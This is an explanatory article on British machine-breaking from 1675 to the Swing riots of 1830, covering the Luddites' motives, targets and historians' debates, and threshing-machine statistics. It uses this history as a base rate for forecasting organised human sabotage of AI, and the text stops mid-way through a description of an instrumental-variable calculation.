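# Forecasting organised sabotage of AI from the history of machine-breaking

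## What was machine-breaking, and who did it?

Machine-breaking is deliberate damage to working machinery by people with a grievance about its use or its owner. In Britain, weavers, miners, stocking-makers and farm labourers all broke machines between the late seventeenth century and the 1830s. The best known are the Luddites, textile workers who attacked machinery in the Midlands and the north of England from 1811. Much of the breaking was about wages, and many of the broken machines had stood in the same districts for years without trouble, so the modern use of "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology is misleading.

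Sabotage is a wider term than machine-breaking. It covers deliberate damage to, or obstruction of, an employer's or operator's equipment, data or work, so it includes a clerk corrupting a file as well as a crowd breaking machines at a mill. Organised sabotage is sabotage by several people who coordinate their targets, timing or demands. Most of the historical cases were organised in this sense. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* treats machine-breaking as almost exclusively a collective act. It also counts planned and threatened attacks, which makes its list of cases longer than if it counted only actual damage.

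The history of machine-breaking is useful for forecasting organised sabotage of AI because AI has been in wide use for only a few years, too short a time to give a reliable base rate (how often an event has happened among comparable cases). The British record covers a century and a half and many kinds of labour-saving technology, meaning equipment or software that produces the same output with less human work. According to an article from LSE, riots in 1830 were twice as likely in counties where farmers used the new threshing machines as in counties without them. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* draws on the Luddites to discuss how workers might resist the labour-saving products of today's large technology companies. The comparison with the present may still be a poor one, since an eighteenth-century weaver usually had no vote and no lasting union, and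 worked in an economy very unlike ours.

### The main British waves

- 1675, London: silk weavers destroyed at least 85 "engine-looms" belonging to 24 owners, a count by the historian Tim Harris that Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution* quotes.
- 1726–27, West of England: weavers facing lower piece rates broke into their masters' houses and ruined wool, cloth and tools.
- 1768–81, the jenny riots: crowds in Lancashire and Somerset attacked spinning jennies, which spun many threads at once.
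- 1802, Wiltshire: shearmen, who finished cloth by hand, fought the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same work.
- 1811–16, the Luddites: stocking-makers in the East Midlands, cloth finishers in Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire broke machines under one borrowed name.
- 1816, East Anglia: labourers broke threshing machines and drainage ploughs in a season of riots over food and wages.
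- 1822, East Anglia: labourers in Norfolk and Suffolk again destroyed threshing machines, and the courts tried nearly 120 men.
- 1826, Lancashire: crowds broke some 1,000 power looms in three days, at a time when, as Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* relates, even handloom weavers with work could scarcely live on their pay.
- 1830, the Swing riots: farm labourers attacked threshing machines across southern and eastern England, part of a wider unrest of more than 3,000 incidents by the count of the American Economic Association.

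Griffin points out that the outbreaks of 1811 and 1826 happened during financial crises, and those of 1816 and 1830 during depressions.

### Two kinds of machine-breaking

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) distinguishes two kinds of machine-breaking, and most later historians start from this distinction. In the first, workers have no particular objection to the machine, but they want something from their employer and damage it because it is valuable to him. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". In the second, workers object to the machine itself because it does their job with fewer people.

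The miners' strike at Long Benton, near Newcastle, in March 1789 is a clear example of machine-breaking as a bargaining tactic. Griffin describes how the strikers destroyed the pithead gear and then smashed the pumping engines at some other collieries to stop all work. They chose this equipment because deep mining was impossible without it; none of it had replaced a miner. Miners in the same coalfield had used the same tactic in the riots of 1765, when they smashed machines and set coal on fire in a dispute over their freedom to choose a new employer at the end of their annual contract.

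Hobsbawm argues that workers broke machines rather than simply stopping work because strikes were hard to hold together. Poor workers had no strike fund, some would drift back, and in trades such as stocking-making they worked in cottages across dozens of villages, where nobody could picket them. Breaking a machine guaranteed a stoppage for a while, even if some workers wavered. Hobsbawm cites an 1814 letter by the town clerk of Nottingham about the hosiery trade. The men at one firm mostly owned their own frames, so they could hurt it by withdrawing their labour. Most firms controlled the knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that destroying frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms. Wykes (1978), writing on the hosiery trade of Leicester, likewise found that violence to coerce the employer tended to be the most common form of social protest at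 a time when strikes were rare.

The London riots of 1675 belong to the other kind. Paolo Sarotti, the Venetian envoy, described them in dispatches printed in British History Online's *Venice* (1947). The new looms made ribbons and trimmings, and one person could weave more on them in a day than in a week on an ordinary loom. At first they did little harm, because few weavers could afford one. As more people bought them, ribbons became plentiful and the price fell. The weavers with ordinary looms petitioned the magistrates many times for a ban. The judges refused, saying a ban would injure trade and the liberty of the people, and the weavers then agreed to go to their competitors' houses and burn the machines.

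The evidence against one of the ringleaders suggests that the weavers wanted to stop the engthe looms from being used. According to *A True Narrative of All the Proceed Against the Weavers*, an account of the trial printed that year, he got a loom owner to sign a bond promising never to use the engine again, with a penalty of £100. The crowd left once the owner had signed. A wage rise would not have helped these men, because they were attacking rivals in the same trade rather than their employers.

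Predicting the two kinds requires different evidence. Damage as a bargaining tool tends to occur during disputes, such as after a sudden wage cut or in the season when annual contracts come up for renewal, which Hobsbawm thought especially suited to it. The target is whatever the employer can least afford to lose, old or new, and in the West of England that included wool, finished cloth, hayricks and barns. Hostility to a labour-saving machine grows as the machine spreads, which can be long after its invention. A newsletter of August 1675 on Folgerpedia dated the hated loom to Queen Elizabeth's day, some seventy years earlier. For AI, a forecaster worried about the first kind would watch pay negotiations and identify the systems an employer cannot do without, whether or not those systems replace anyone. One worried about the second would watch adoption and prices in particular trades.

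Real cases do not always fit one category. Hobsbawm describes the Spitalfields weavers rioting against machines in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719, against immigrants who worked below the rate in 1736 and against rate-cutting in the 1760s. In Hobsbawm's reading, they were protecting their employment and customary living throughout, and the machine was one threat among several. Lancashire crowds in the riots of 1778–80 destroyed the larger jennies, which were suitable only for factories, but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, so they did not object to the labour-saving machine in every setting. Motives varied by region even among the Luddites. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, takes resistance to labour-saving technology as the one thing the movement had in common, but adds that the original Nottinghamshire Luddites fit this description least well, because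 their quarrel was with piece rates and broken customs.

Historians also disagree about whether machine-breaking was a substitute for unions. Hobsbawm saw it as a form of trade unionism in trades that hardly had organised unions yet. Griffin doubts this because workers in Wiltshire in 1802 had a short-lived union of sorts and used strikes, threatening letters and the courts as well as attacking mills. But Griffin accepts a correction from the historian Matthew Roberts, who found that neither unions nor lawsuits played a central part in the villages around Nottingham. So neither the presence nor the absence of a union is good evidence that sabotage will not happen.

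### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to decline, exit (leaving for something better) and voice (staying and protesting). Both kinds of machine-breaking are voice, as are petitions, strikes and riots, but these differ greatly in how much people risk by using them. The London weavers of 1675 started with a petition, the least risky of these.

Some displaced workers (people who lose work or pay because a machine or program now does their tasks) never rioted for long, partly because they could find other work. When spinning jennies first appeared around Blackburn and Bolton in the late 1760s, crowds burned some of them. But the cotton industry was growing so fast that it soon hired people the machines would otherwise have left without work, and the resistance faded.

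British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, a history of the Wiltshire cloth trade, describes how spinning machines spread through the county in the late 1780s without disturbance, probably because the people who lost work were mainly women, scattered across the countryside and unable to make their distress felt. Landlords and parish officers did complain once the cost of poor relief rose, and in 1793 they offered to pay clothiers a subsidy to keep sending spinning out to the villages. Scribbling, an early stage of preparing wool, was work that men did together in workshops. When a clothier at Bradford-on-Avon adapted a machine for it in 1791, a crowd rioted and burned the machine. Growth in machine-made yarn later created more weaving, which employed the displaced scribblers and many of the women. The men could act together more easily than the women, and in the short run that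 seems to have mattered more than the size of the loss. A forecaster who had counted only lost work would have expected trouble from the spinners.

### Who took part and who sympathised

The participants were nearly all men. Of the 201 suspects brought to court after the London riots of 1675, eleven were women, according to Harris. This may be partly an English pattern. In Normandy in 1789, where crowds wrecked hundreds of spinning machines in the first months of the French Revolution, the authorities arrested 141 men and 41 women, according to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*. Arrests are an imperfect guide to who was in a crowd, but policing alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

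Many of the men were skilled. Hobsbawm judged the shearmen to be the most persistent breakers and attributed this to their skill and organisation, which helped them keep much of their control over hiring even after machines took over some of the work. Many breakers also lived outside the towns. Griffin considers machine-breaking more rural than urban, since so much weaving, knitting and mining went on in villages, though London in 1675 is an exception. Not all breakers were skilled, however. Of the nearly 120 men tried in East Anglia in 1822, all but five were farm workers, and the five were two farmers, an innkeeper, a carpenter and a shoemaker.

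Not every participant stood to lose a job. Colliers joined the attacks on Lancashire's cotton mills in 1812. In Normandy, fewer than three in ten of those arrested worked in textiles, though the Revolution and a food shortage had brought people onto the streets for many other reasons. A forecast based only on displaced workers will leave out some of the people who take part.

Many more people approved of machine-breaking, or at least kept quiet about it, than took part. Hobsbawm states that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. When fires broke out on the property of Wiltshire clothiers in 1802, farm workers refused to help put them out. Some of this support came from neighbourly feeling and some from business interests. Small producers disliked machines that only their larger competitors could afford,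 and the wool merchants and manufacturers of Rossendale in Lancashire had passed resolutions against power looms years before workers smashed them. At Ditchingham in Norfolk in 1822, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break a threshing machine. During the Swing riots, some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to destroy. So many magistrates advised giving up the machines that Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property.

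### Gaps in the record

This history relies on written records, and most discontent left no trace in them. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson in Wimbledon, then a country parish, installed a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' corn as well. Local labourers muttered threats, and people expected a fire. Historians know this because a farming journal happened to mention it, but they do not know whether there was a fire. Griffin suspects that there was much more discontent of this kind than the surviving cases show, because threats were seldom recorded and grumbling hardly ever was.

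Attacks were more likely to reach print, particularly if they happened near a large town, but even then the details are poor. Sarotti put the rioters of 1675 at more than a thousand, while another report that Harris cites put the number above 30,000 weavers in the City of London alone. The newsletter on Folgerpedia dismissed them as "loose disorderly persons, who call themselves silke weavers", a hostility typical of the people who wrote these accounts. For a weavers' wage riot at Bradford-on-Avon, HiSCoD, a database of historical conflicts, lists both the number of participants and the involvement of women as "undetermined". Other sources sometimes fill the gaps. Griffin writes that nothing is known of what preceded the attacks of 1675, but the Venetian dispatches on British History Online mention the failed petitions.

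Navickas observes in *What Happened to Class?* that historians tend to favour protests that are easy to identify and categorise, and that sorting protests into types can separate actions that belonged together. Historians have not systematically studied machine-breaking in Wales or Scotland, and have done very little work on it in the metal trades of the West Midlands. Griffin thinks the standard count of machines broken in 1830 is far too low. Hobsbawm, however, argued that early industrialists had exaggerated the Lancashire riots in their mythology, because Manchester's manufacturers liked to remember themselves as heroes.

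The worst gap in the data for a base rate is the number of machines that people installed without provoking an attack, which hardly anyone recorded. Without that number, we can't say how often new machines did provoke attacks. In West Sussex, for example, the first threshing mill was built on a farm at Bignor nearly forty years before the attacks of 1830, and a count that begins with the riots leaves those years out.

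## Why did the Luddites destroy machines in 1811–1816?

The Luddites worked in three trades and broke machines for different reasons. In the Midlands, stocking-makers attacked knitting frames, which their trade had used for two centuries, because some employers were using them to make cheap goods at low pay. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, the machines were newer, and workers expected the machines to destroy their trades. All three groups faced an economic slump and high food prices, and none could get Parliament to protect their work.

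### Petitions and lost protection

The stocking-makers, also called framework knitters, had been through a similar dispute a generation earlier. In 1776–77 they formed an association to stop employers from taking on too many apprentices and untrained workers. It was strong enough to help elect a friendly MP for Nottingham in 1778, but its petitions and a bill to regulate wages and apprenticeship both failed. According to Griffin, the knitters then sacked the houses in Nottingham and Arnold of Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence to Parliament against them, and destroyed some 300 of his frames. In 1783, after soldiers dispersed another protest in Nottingham, the crowd broke frames in the surrounding villages. The name Ludd also seems to date from these years. Griffin traces it to a Ned Lud who destroyed frames in Leicester in 1779. In the story Randall tells, Ned was an apprentice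 who flattened the works of his frame with a hammer when his master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust it.

In the woollen trades, old laws had restricted some machinery and barred employers from hiring men who had not served an apprenticeship. The large manufacturers campaigned against these laws from 1803, and Parliament repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers had also petitioned for help, once with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures, but got nothing useful. They won a 20% pay rise by striking in 1808, but employers began cutting wages again when trade stagnated in late 1810.

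The repeal did not directly affect the framework knitters, whose trade was hosiery. They relied on a charter from Charles II, which they believed allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In 1812, after the worst of the frame-breaking, they petitioned Parliament for a new law to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that July.

In 1779 the violence followed the failure of a petition, but in 1812 most of it came before the petition failed. The 1812 failure did not set off another wave of the same size, although by then many troops were stationed in the district. A rejected petition is a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict sabotage.

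### Why the attacks began in 1811

Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, points out that none of the knitters' complaints was new in 1811. Long-standing grievances can explain who was angry and about what, but not why the Luddite attacks began that year.

The most likely trigger was an economic slump. From 1807 Britain blockaded French-controlled European ports under rules called the Orders in Council. The United States objected and closed its ports to British ships in 1809, so the makers of Lancashire cottons and Yorkshire woollens lost a major market. By April 1812 more than £1 million worth of cloth lay unsold in Yorkshire warehouses. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were also poor. Wheat reached 126 shillings a quarter in May 1812, double its average price in the 1790s, according to Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the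 Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*.

The knitters had little money in reserve. According to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, an average Nottingham knitter in 1714 earned 10 shillings and 6 pence for a four-day week. About a century later, by a contemporary estimate that Roberts cites, knitters in the coarser branches earned around 7 shillings a week, when a large loaf cost more than a shilling. About two-thirds of knitters worked in those branches.

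The slump hurt most people in the manufacturing districts, but many of them rioted over food or petitioned for relief, so hunger doesn't explain why others attacked machines. Randall thinks the crisis brought an existing quarrel over machinery to a head but did not make Luddism inevitable. A forecaster could use long-running grievances to judge which trade and equipment are at risk, and wages, orders and food prices to judge when attacks are likely.

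### The Midlands: old machines and cheap stockings

Merchants called hosiers controlled the Midlands knitting trade and sent work out to the villages. Knitters who rented their frames owed rent even in weeks when they had no work. During the boom after 1802, people from outside the trade bought frames to rent out. This drew in more workers, and the knitters accused the new owners of being among the first to cut pay.

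The knitters particularly hated "cut-ups", stockings that were cut from a flat sheet of fabric made on a wide frame and sewn up at the back. A proper stocking came off the frame as a shaped tube. Knitters considered cut-ups shoddy and feared that they would ruin the trade's reputation. Cut-ups also took much less skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women and to "colts", young people who had not served a full apprenticeship.

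Knitters had long used the wide frame for pantaloons and other goods without dispute, and only its use for stockings was recent. Even people at the time were confused about whether the frame was new. The *Nottingham Journal* reported that the Luddites were breaking frames of a new construction, while the *Nottingham Review* said that the construction had nothing to do with it and the trouble was the worthless goods. The main complaint was that the frame allowed hosiers to replace trained men with lower-paid people, not that it needed fewer workers.

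The first action did no lasting damage. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires, small parts that a frame needed to work. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages", in Griffin's word, and would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices and hired apprenticed men. The hosiers refused. On 11 March hundreds of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place, "clamouring for work and a more liberal price" (quoted in English Local History, *Frame Breaking in Nottingham 1811*, 2026). Dragoons paraded until nine in the evening. The crowd went on to Arnold and broke 50 or 60 frames that night.

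More attacks followed, and on 26 March the hosiers resolved to recommend a return to the old prices. The attacks largely stopped for the summer. Two magistrates the government had sent from London thought the short nights had also helped. But the agreement broke down in the autumn as trade got worse and more hosiers used wide frames for stockings.

The attack at Bulwell on 10 November shows how carefully the Luddites could choose what to break. A hosier there, probably named Edward Hollingworth, had received a letter from "Ned Lud" telling him to take down his frames or pay properly for fully fashioned work. When the Luddites came to his house, the defenders fired on them, killing John Westby and driving the others off. According to Gedling Borough Council's *The Luddites*, his companions carried his body to a safe distance, then returned and forced their way in. They smashed all the wide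 frames and wrecked the furniture but left the standard frames alone, which suggests that they did not object to machinery in general.

By late November the knitters were also breaking ordinary frames if the hosier paid below the agreed rate, and in some places if a woman worked them. The terms of work mattered more than the type of machine, and the attacks were mostly what Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". When some hosiers agreed to raise prices, the knitters published an address that thanked them and listed the firms, which Randall takes as a sign that the firms' property would be safe. In Derbyshire the hosiers made concessions little more than a week after the first attacks there, and Roberts thinks this helped confine the trouble to villages near the Nottinghamshire border. Lace workers generally earned more than stocking-makers, and very few of the roughly 1,000 frames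 broken by February 1812 were lace frames.

The Luddites' discipline was far from perfect. Roberts gives examples of Luddites stealing from their victims and breaking frames during negotiations. In Mansfield, they stabbed a woman who tried to stop them from breaking her frames and left her for dead. Roberts also interprets the attacks on frames worked by women partly as men defending their position in the trade.

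The last big Midlands attack was on a new machine, John Heathcoat's frame, which made lace automatically and more cheaply. In June 1816 sixteen men broke more than fifty of these frames at his factory in Loughborough. Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising* notes that his firm had just cut wages by a third. The University of Nottingham also links the recruitment of the gang to a fall in wages. Evidence at the trial showed that the leader, James Towle, had been out of work at some point before the attack and had pawned clothes to get by. Although the technology was new, pay was probably the immediate trigger here too.

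### Yorkshire: from small workshops to defended mills

In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, who did the same work as the Wiltshire shearmen. They raised the nap of the cloth, a job the gig mill could do, and trimmed it with heavy hand shears, which the shearing frame replaced. Gig mills had been causing disputes for decades. Manufacturers in the Huddersfield district had been introducing shearing frames since the early 1800s, but slowly, partly because they feared retaliation. William Horsfall installed them in his mill near Marsden in 1807, and William Cartwright and others followed from 1809.

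This machine did replace skilled labour, and the croppers expected it to end their trade. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* nevertheless argues that a general dislike of technology did not cause the attacks, because the cloth industry had been adopting machines since the watermill in the thirteenth century. It attributes them to fear of unemployment and a wish to keep up standards of craftsmanship. The slump made matters worse by squeezing the small master dressers, who finished cloth in their own workshops. Working by hand, they could not match the big mills' prices, and some reluctantly bought shearing frames.

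The attacks began with these small workshops. On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces broke shearing frames at two sites near Huddersfield. Afterwards their leader called the roll by number instead of name. In late March about forty men seized the watchman at a mill in Rawdon, near Leeds, broke the frames and were gone in twenty minutes. James Brook, a dresser at Honley, had already dismantled his new frame out of fear. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged, although at other workshops they broke hand shears too.

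The authorities could not guard so many scattered buildings. By early April most of the small masters had either taken down their frames or lost them, so the remaining frames were mainly in large mills. On 9 April about 300 people broke into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury and did an estimated £700 of damage. Two or three nights later a large party attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had put stone slabs at the windows for cover, and soldiers slept there every night. The attackers hammered at the doors under heavy fire, then withdrew, leaving two dying men behind.

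After this the croppers turned on the owners. On 18 April someone shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. Horsfall had fortified his mill and set up cannon, and before the end of the month attackers shot him dead as he rode home from Huddersfield market. The *Leeds Mercury* wrote at the time that his killers knew his premises were "too well defended to justify an attack on his property". This looks like target displacement, a shift of attacks from protected targets to less protected ones. Navickas gives more direct support for this, because in her account the Luddites tried and failed to take Horsfall's mill the day before they killed him.

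Displacement is probably not the whole explanation. The deaths at Rawfolds had enraged the croppers, and people chalked demands for vengeance on doors and walls. Horsfall was a leading opponent of the Luddites and had allegedly said he would ride up to his saddle girths in their blood. He might have been in danger even if his mill had been undefended.

Once troops had arrived in force in Nottinghamshire, the London magistrates reported that Luddites were choosing "lone or detached houses", and revenge isn't needed to explain that choice. But in April 1812, when stocking frames were still fairly easy to attack, two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a Nottingham hosier who was said to have cut the pay of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Defending machines can push attackers towards people, but attacks on people also happen for other reasons.

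Farmers in the West Riding of Yorkshire feared that their threshing machines would be next. Someone burned a barn containing a threshing machine near Barnsley on 17 April, and there was a similar fire at Soothill on 10 May. Magistrates blamed Luddites, but nobody identified the culprits. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary that he thought no farm worker in the neighbourhood was out of work. He thought the neighbours who hurriedly dismantled their machines were making an attack more likely.

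### Lancashire and Cheshire: power looms, food and politics

The cotton weavers targeted the power loom, which wove cloth by water or steam and threatened the families who wove at home. Edmund Cartwright had invented one around 1787, but it worked badly. A Manchester factory that tried an improved version burned down in suspicious circumstances in 1791. Power looms could not weave coarse calico at a profit until about 1811. They did replace labour, but large factories were only beginning to install them. The weavers were reacting mainly to losses they expected, at a time when piece rates were already falling.

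They first tried and failed to persuade manufacturers to limit the looms. Threatening letters reached Stockport manufacturers in February 1812, and in March men threw lit torches into a power-loom factory there. In April the attacks became mixed up with other unrest. A political riot broke out at the Manchester Exchange when radicals gathered in large numbers to oppose a planned Tory meeting, and some of the crowd went on to attack a mill. A few days later, spinners, colliers and carters seized food in Macclesfield. The next day a crowd smashed windows at several Stockport mills, and more than 3,000 people then broke into a weaving factory at Edgley and destroyed the looms. Two men dressed as women, calling themselves "General Ludd's wives", led crowds around the district demanding food and money.

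On 20 April a crowd attacked Daniel Burton's power-loom factory at Middleton, near Manchester. Gunfire from the mill drove them back and fatally wounded five people. The crowd then turned on the houses of Burton's employees and destroyed the furniture. The next day they came back with armed miners, failed again to get into the mill, and destroyed Burton's own house. Here the crowd moved from a defended target to undefended ones within hours rather than weeks. Of the seven people killed in the fighting with troops that followed the attack, only two were cotton workers, and the others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

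Four days later rioters burned a mill with about 170 steam looms at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Soldiers had come that morning after a warning, found nobody and left.

It's hard to say how much of the unrest in Lancashire was about looms. Griffin considers the amount of machine-breaking there relatively small, but weavers were hostile to the looms before the food riots began. High food prices and political anger probably drew much larger crowds than a dispute over weaving alone would have, so the number of rioters would be a poor measure of hostility to the looms.

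### Where the attacks happened

The best figures on location are for the Midlands. Roberts collected reports of 151 Luddite incidents in the two main phases, in March and April 1811 and from October 1811 to February 1812. Only 27 of them happened outside Nottinghamshire. Within the county he located 123 episodes of frame-breaking:

| Place | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Nottingham | 16 |
| Radford | 16 |
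| Basford | 15 |
| Arnold | 8 |
| Bulwell | 7 |
| Other places | 61 |

Nottingham had about a quarter of the county's frames but only 13% of the episodes. The historians Randall and Charlesworth had earlier calculated that well over a quarter of the frames broken in the county were in the town. Roberts could not tell how they reached that figure. Both results might be right, since one attack could break a single frame or dozens. Some of the frames broken in Nottingham were there only because hosiers had brought them in from the villages for safety.

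Village knitters were generally poorer than those in Nottingham, but Roberts thinks opportunity mattered more than poverty. Workshops in Nottingham were often on the top floor of a three-storey house in a well-policed street, and some Luddites had to escape over the rooftops. Village workshops were often on the ground floor, with fields and woods nearby. Gunshots could signal to the next village, and the Luddites could post guards on the roads to stop anyone from fetching help.

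These numbers show where attacks happened but don't fully explain why. Witnesses often remarked that some knitting villages took part and others did not, but Roberts's count does not compare the two groups' frames, pay and poverty. Newer databases have so far added little independent evidence. For example, HiSCoD's entry for Arnold in early 1811 takes its description from Randall.

### Trade unionists, defenders of custom or revolutionaries?

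Historians disagree about what kind of movement Luddism was. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson suggested that a single union organisation might have directed both the frame-breaking and the knitters' lawful campaign in Parliament. Malcolm Thomis argued in 1970 that the Luddites were neither revolutionaries nor trade unionists, and that they broke machines as a deliberate policy where unions were weak or missing.

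Randall rejects Thomis's claim about weak unions. The croppers had one of the most powerful craft unions outside London, and the cotton weavers had organised a strike across their region in 1808. The framework knitters collected over 10,000 signatures within days for their 1812 petition. Randall doubts that the petitioners and the frame-breakers were separate groups, because the same communities had protected the Luddites all winter.

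But Roberts found that the town of Nottingham supplied 2,629 of the Nottinghamshire signatures and the rest of the county only 2,078, although most of the frames were in the villages. A delegate from Basford complained that the campaign neglected the makers of plain stockings. This makes Thompson's idea of a single directing organisation unlikely, at least for the villages, where most of the attacks took place. The villagers may still have been organised, since they had ties of family and trade and many belonged to friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs).

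Roberts and Navickas both put more weight on rural custom. When landowners enclosed common land, villagers lost places to graze animals and gather firewood, and a year's fuel cost about a month's wages. Basford lost nearly 1,500 acres of common. Families with fewer ways to get by depended more on the frame, so a pay cut hurt them more. At Horbury in Yorkshire, the son of mill owner Joseph Foster received a large share of the land enclosed under an act of 1809. In July 1811 the authorities arrested four labourers for knocking down a wall and fence that blocked a road, and nine months later a crowd wrecked Foster's mill. There is no proof that the same people were involved, and Navickas herself calls the case for rural Luddism "impressionistic".

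The government feared a revolution. Much of the evidence came from spies, whose reports often contradicted one another. One Bolton magistrate's spies told him that 823 weavers had sworn a Luddite oath. Oaths of secrecy were less alarming than they sounded, because trade societies had used them for decades. The London magistrates looked for outside backing for the Luddites in Nottinghamshire and found none. The historian John Dinwiddy concluded that industrial and political plotting became entangled in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire only in the later stages. Most of the drilling and weapons raids also came after the attacks on the big mills had failed.

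A letter to Mr Smith, a Yorkshire master dresser, complicates that order of events. In it, "Ned Ludd Clerk" said the men had begun when they did because the Prince Regent had decided in February 1812 to keep the existing ministers, which "left us no hopes of any Change for the better". The first frames near Huddersfield were broken that month. One anonymous letter can't establish the motives of a hundred men, but politics was part of the reason from the start for at least this writer.

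## Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots of 1830?

Threshing machines were one cause of the Swing riots, but how much of the unrest they caused is very uncertain. Riots were twice as likely where farmers used the machines, and a comparison based on soil suggests that the machines themselves explain at least part of that difference. Riots also spread as people heard about riots nearby, so some places probably rioted that would otherwise have stayed quiet.

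### Threshing as winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Farm labourers did it by hand with a flail, a stick hinged to a longer handle, which they swung down onto the corn. The work was hard, but it lasted through the winter, when farms had little else for them to do. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, estimate that it provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. They cite a Canterbury landowner whose parish (a small district with its own local government and poor relief) had 23 barns and no threshing machines. He thought at least fifteen men would have threshing work in those barns until May.

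Andrew Meikle invented the first successful threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until about 1810, when prices began to fall. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered machines about ten times. Farmers could run the machines using horses and the labour of women and boys, so the men who had threshed by hand lost the work and got no new skilled jobs.

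Unemployment figures from 1834, which exist for only about 600 parishes, fit this account. Parishes with machines had more unemployment in winter and no more in summer, as one would expect if the men had lost their threshing and little else. Caprettini and Voth write that winter unemployment was 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but their summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8% and the average gap between winter and summer at 5.5 percentage points. The 7.6% and 5.5% are therefore probably seasonal gaps rather than unemployment rates.

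### The riots

The riots began around Elham in Kent in August 1830, peaked in late November and had largely ended by March 1831. Farmers and officials received threatening letters signed by a fictitious "Captain Swing", and the riots took his name. According to Caprettini and Voth, the unrest reached 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

Most of the rioters were landless labourers whom tenant farmers hired by the day or the week. They wanted higher wages, more work and an end to the mixing of wages with poor relief. The harvest of 1829 had failed, the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Threshing machines were one complaint among several and had been spreading for twenty years before the riots began.

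In 1969 Hobsbawm and George Rudé listed 1,475 incidents. Randall (2009) reports that local historians later raised the total to 3,283. Most of the increase was in arson, which went from 316 cases to 1,292, while attacks on threshing machines rose only from 390 to 539.

*The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, a working paper by Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017), gives a breakdown from nearly the same records. The published version (2021) adds estimates of how many people usually took part.

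| Type of incident | Number | Usual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Arson | 1,306 | Under 10 |
| Attacks on threshing machines | 538 | 202 |
| Wage riots | 289 | 292 |
| Threatening letters | 270 | Under 10 |
| Robbery | 254 | 122 |
| Riots over tithes (church taxes) | 67 | 496 |
| Other types | 344 | Varied |

Fewer than one in five of these incidents was an attack on a threshing machine. The statistical studies count every incident as a riot, whether it was an anonymous letter or a crowd of hundreds demanding higher wages, so they test whether machines led to more unrest in general. That is a broader question than why people broke machines.

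Randall shares Navickas's doubts about sorting protests into types, because many crowds set out peacefully and changed their behaviour when a farmer resisted, when others joined in or when they had been drinking.

### Parishes with and without machines

Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. To find out which parishes had threshing machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm with a machine for sale or lease, and in others a manufacturer listed its customers. They added machines recorded in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official farm surveys. This gave only about 600 machines in total, and almost 95% of parishes had none on record.

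The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded threshing machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Recorded machines were so rare that about nine in ten of the parishes with riots had no machine on record.

Places with machines might have differed from other places in ways that also made riots more likely. To account for this, Caprettini and Voth used regression to estimate how riots varied with machines while holding constant population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each recorded machine in a parish was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 more when they also allowed for differences between regions. The average parish had 0.308 riots, so either increase would more than double that average.

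The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) was only 0.07. But the regression accounts for only about 6% of the variation in riots between parishes. Most of the variation came from other factors, or from machines that the newspapers never mentioned.

A regression also can't establish that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would make the estimated effect too small. Some unmeasured hardship might have encouraged both machines and riots, which would make it too large. Caprettini and Voth calculate that unmeasured differences would need to be about 55% as important as the measured ones to cancel out the result. They consider this high, though economists commonly use 100% as the benchmark.

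### Using soil to separate cause from coincidence

The ideal test would assign threshing machines to parishes by lottery. Parishes that won a machine would, on average, be otherwise like those that didn't, so any difference in riots would be due to the machines. Dividing that difference by the difference in machines would give the number of riots each machine caused.

An instrumental variable is a substitute for the lottery. It affects how many machines a parish has, but is connected with riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth used the share of a parish's land that was heavy soil, which is rich in clay.

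Parishes with more heavy soil had fewer threshing machines because they grew less wheat. Most British clay holds water and is difficult to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat, their most valuable crop, on lighter land. Wheat was also the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. The soil data come from a 2007 geological map, but the map describes the material under the topsoil, and two centuries of farming are unlikely to have changed that material.

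The calculation has three steps:

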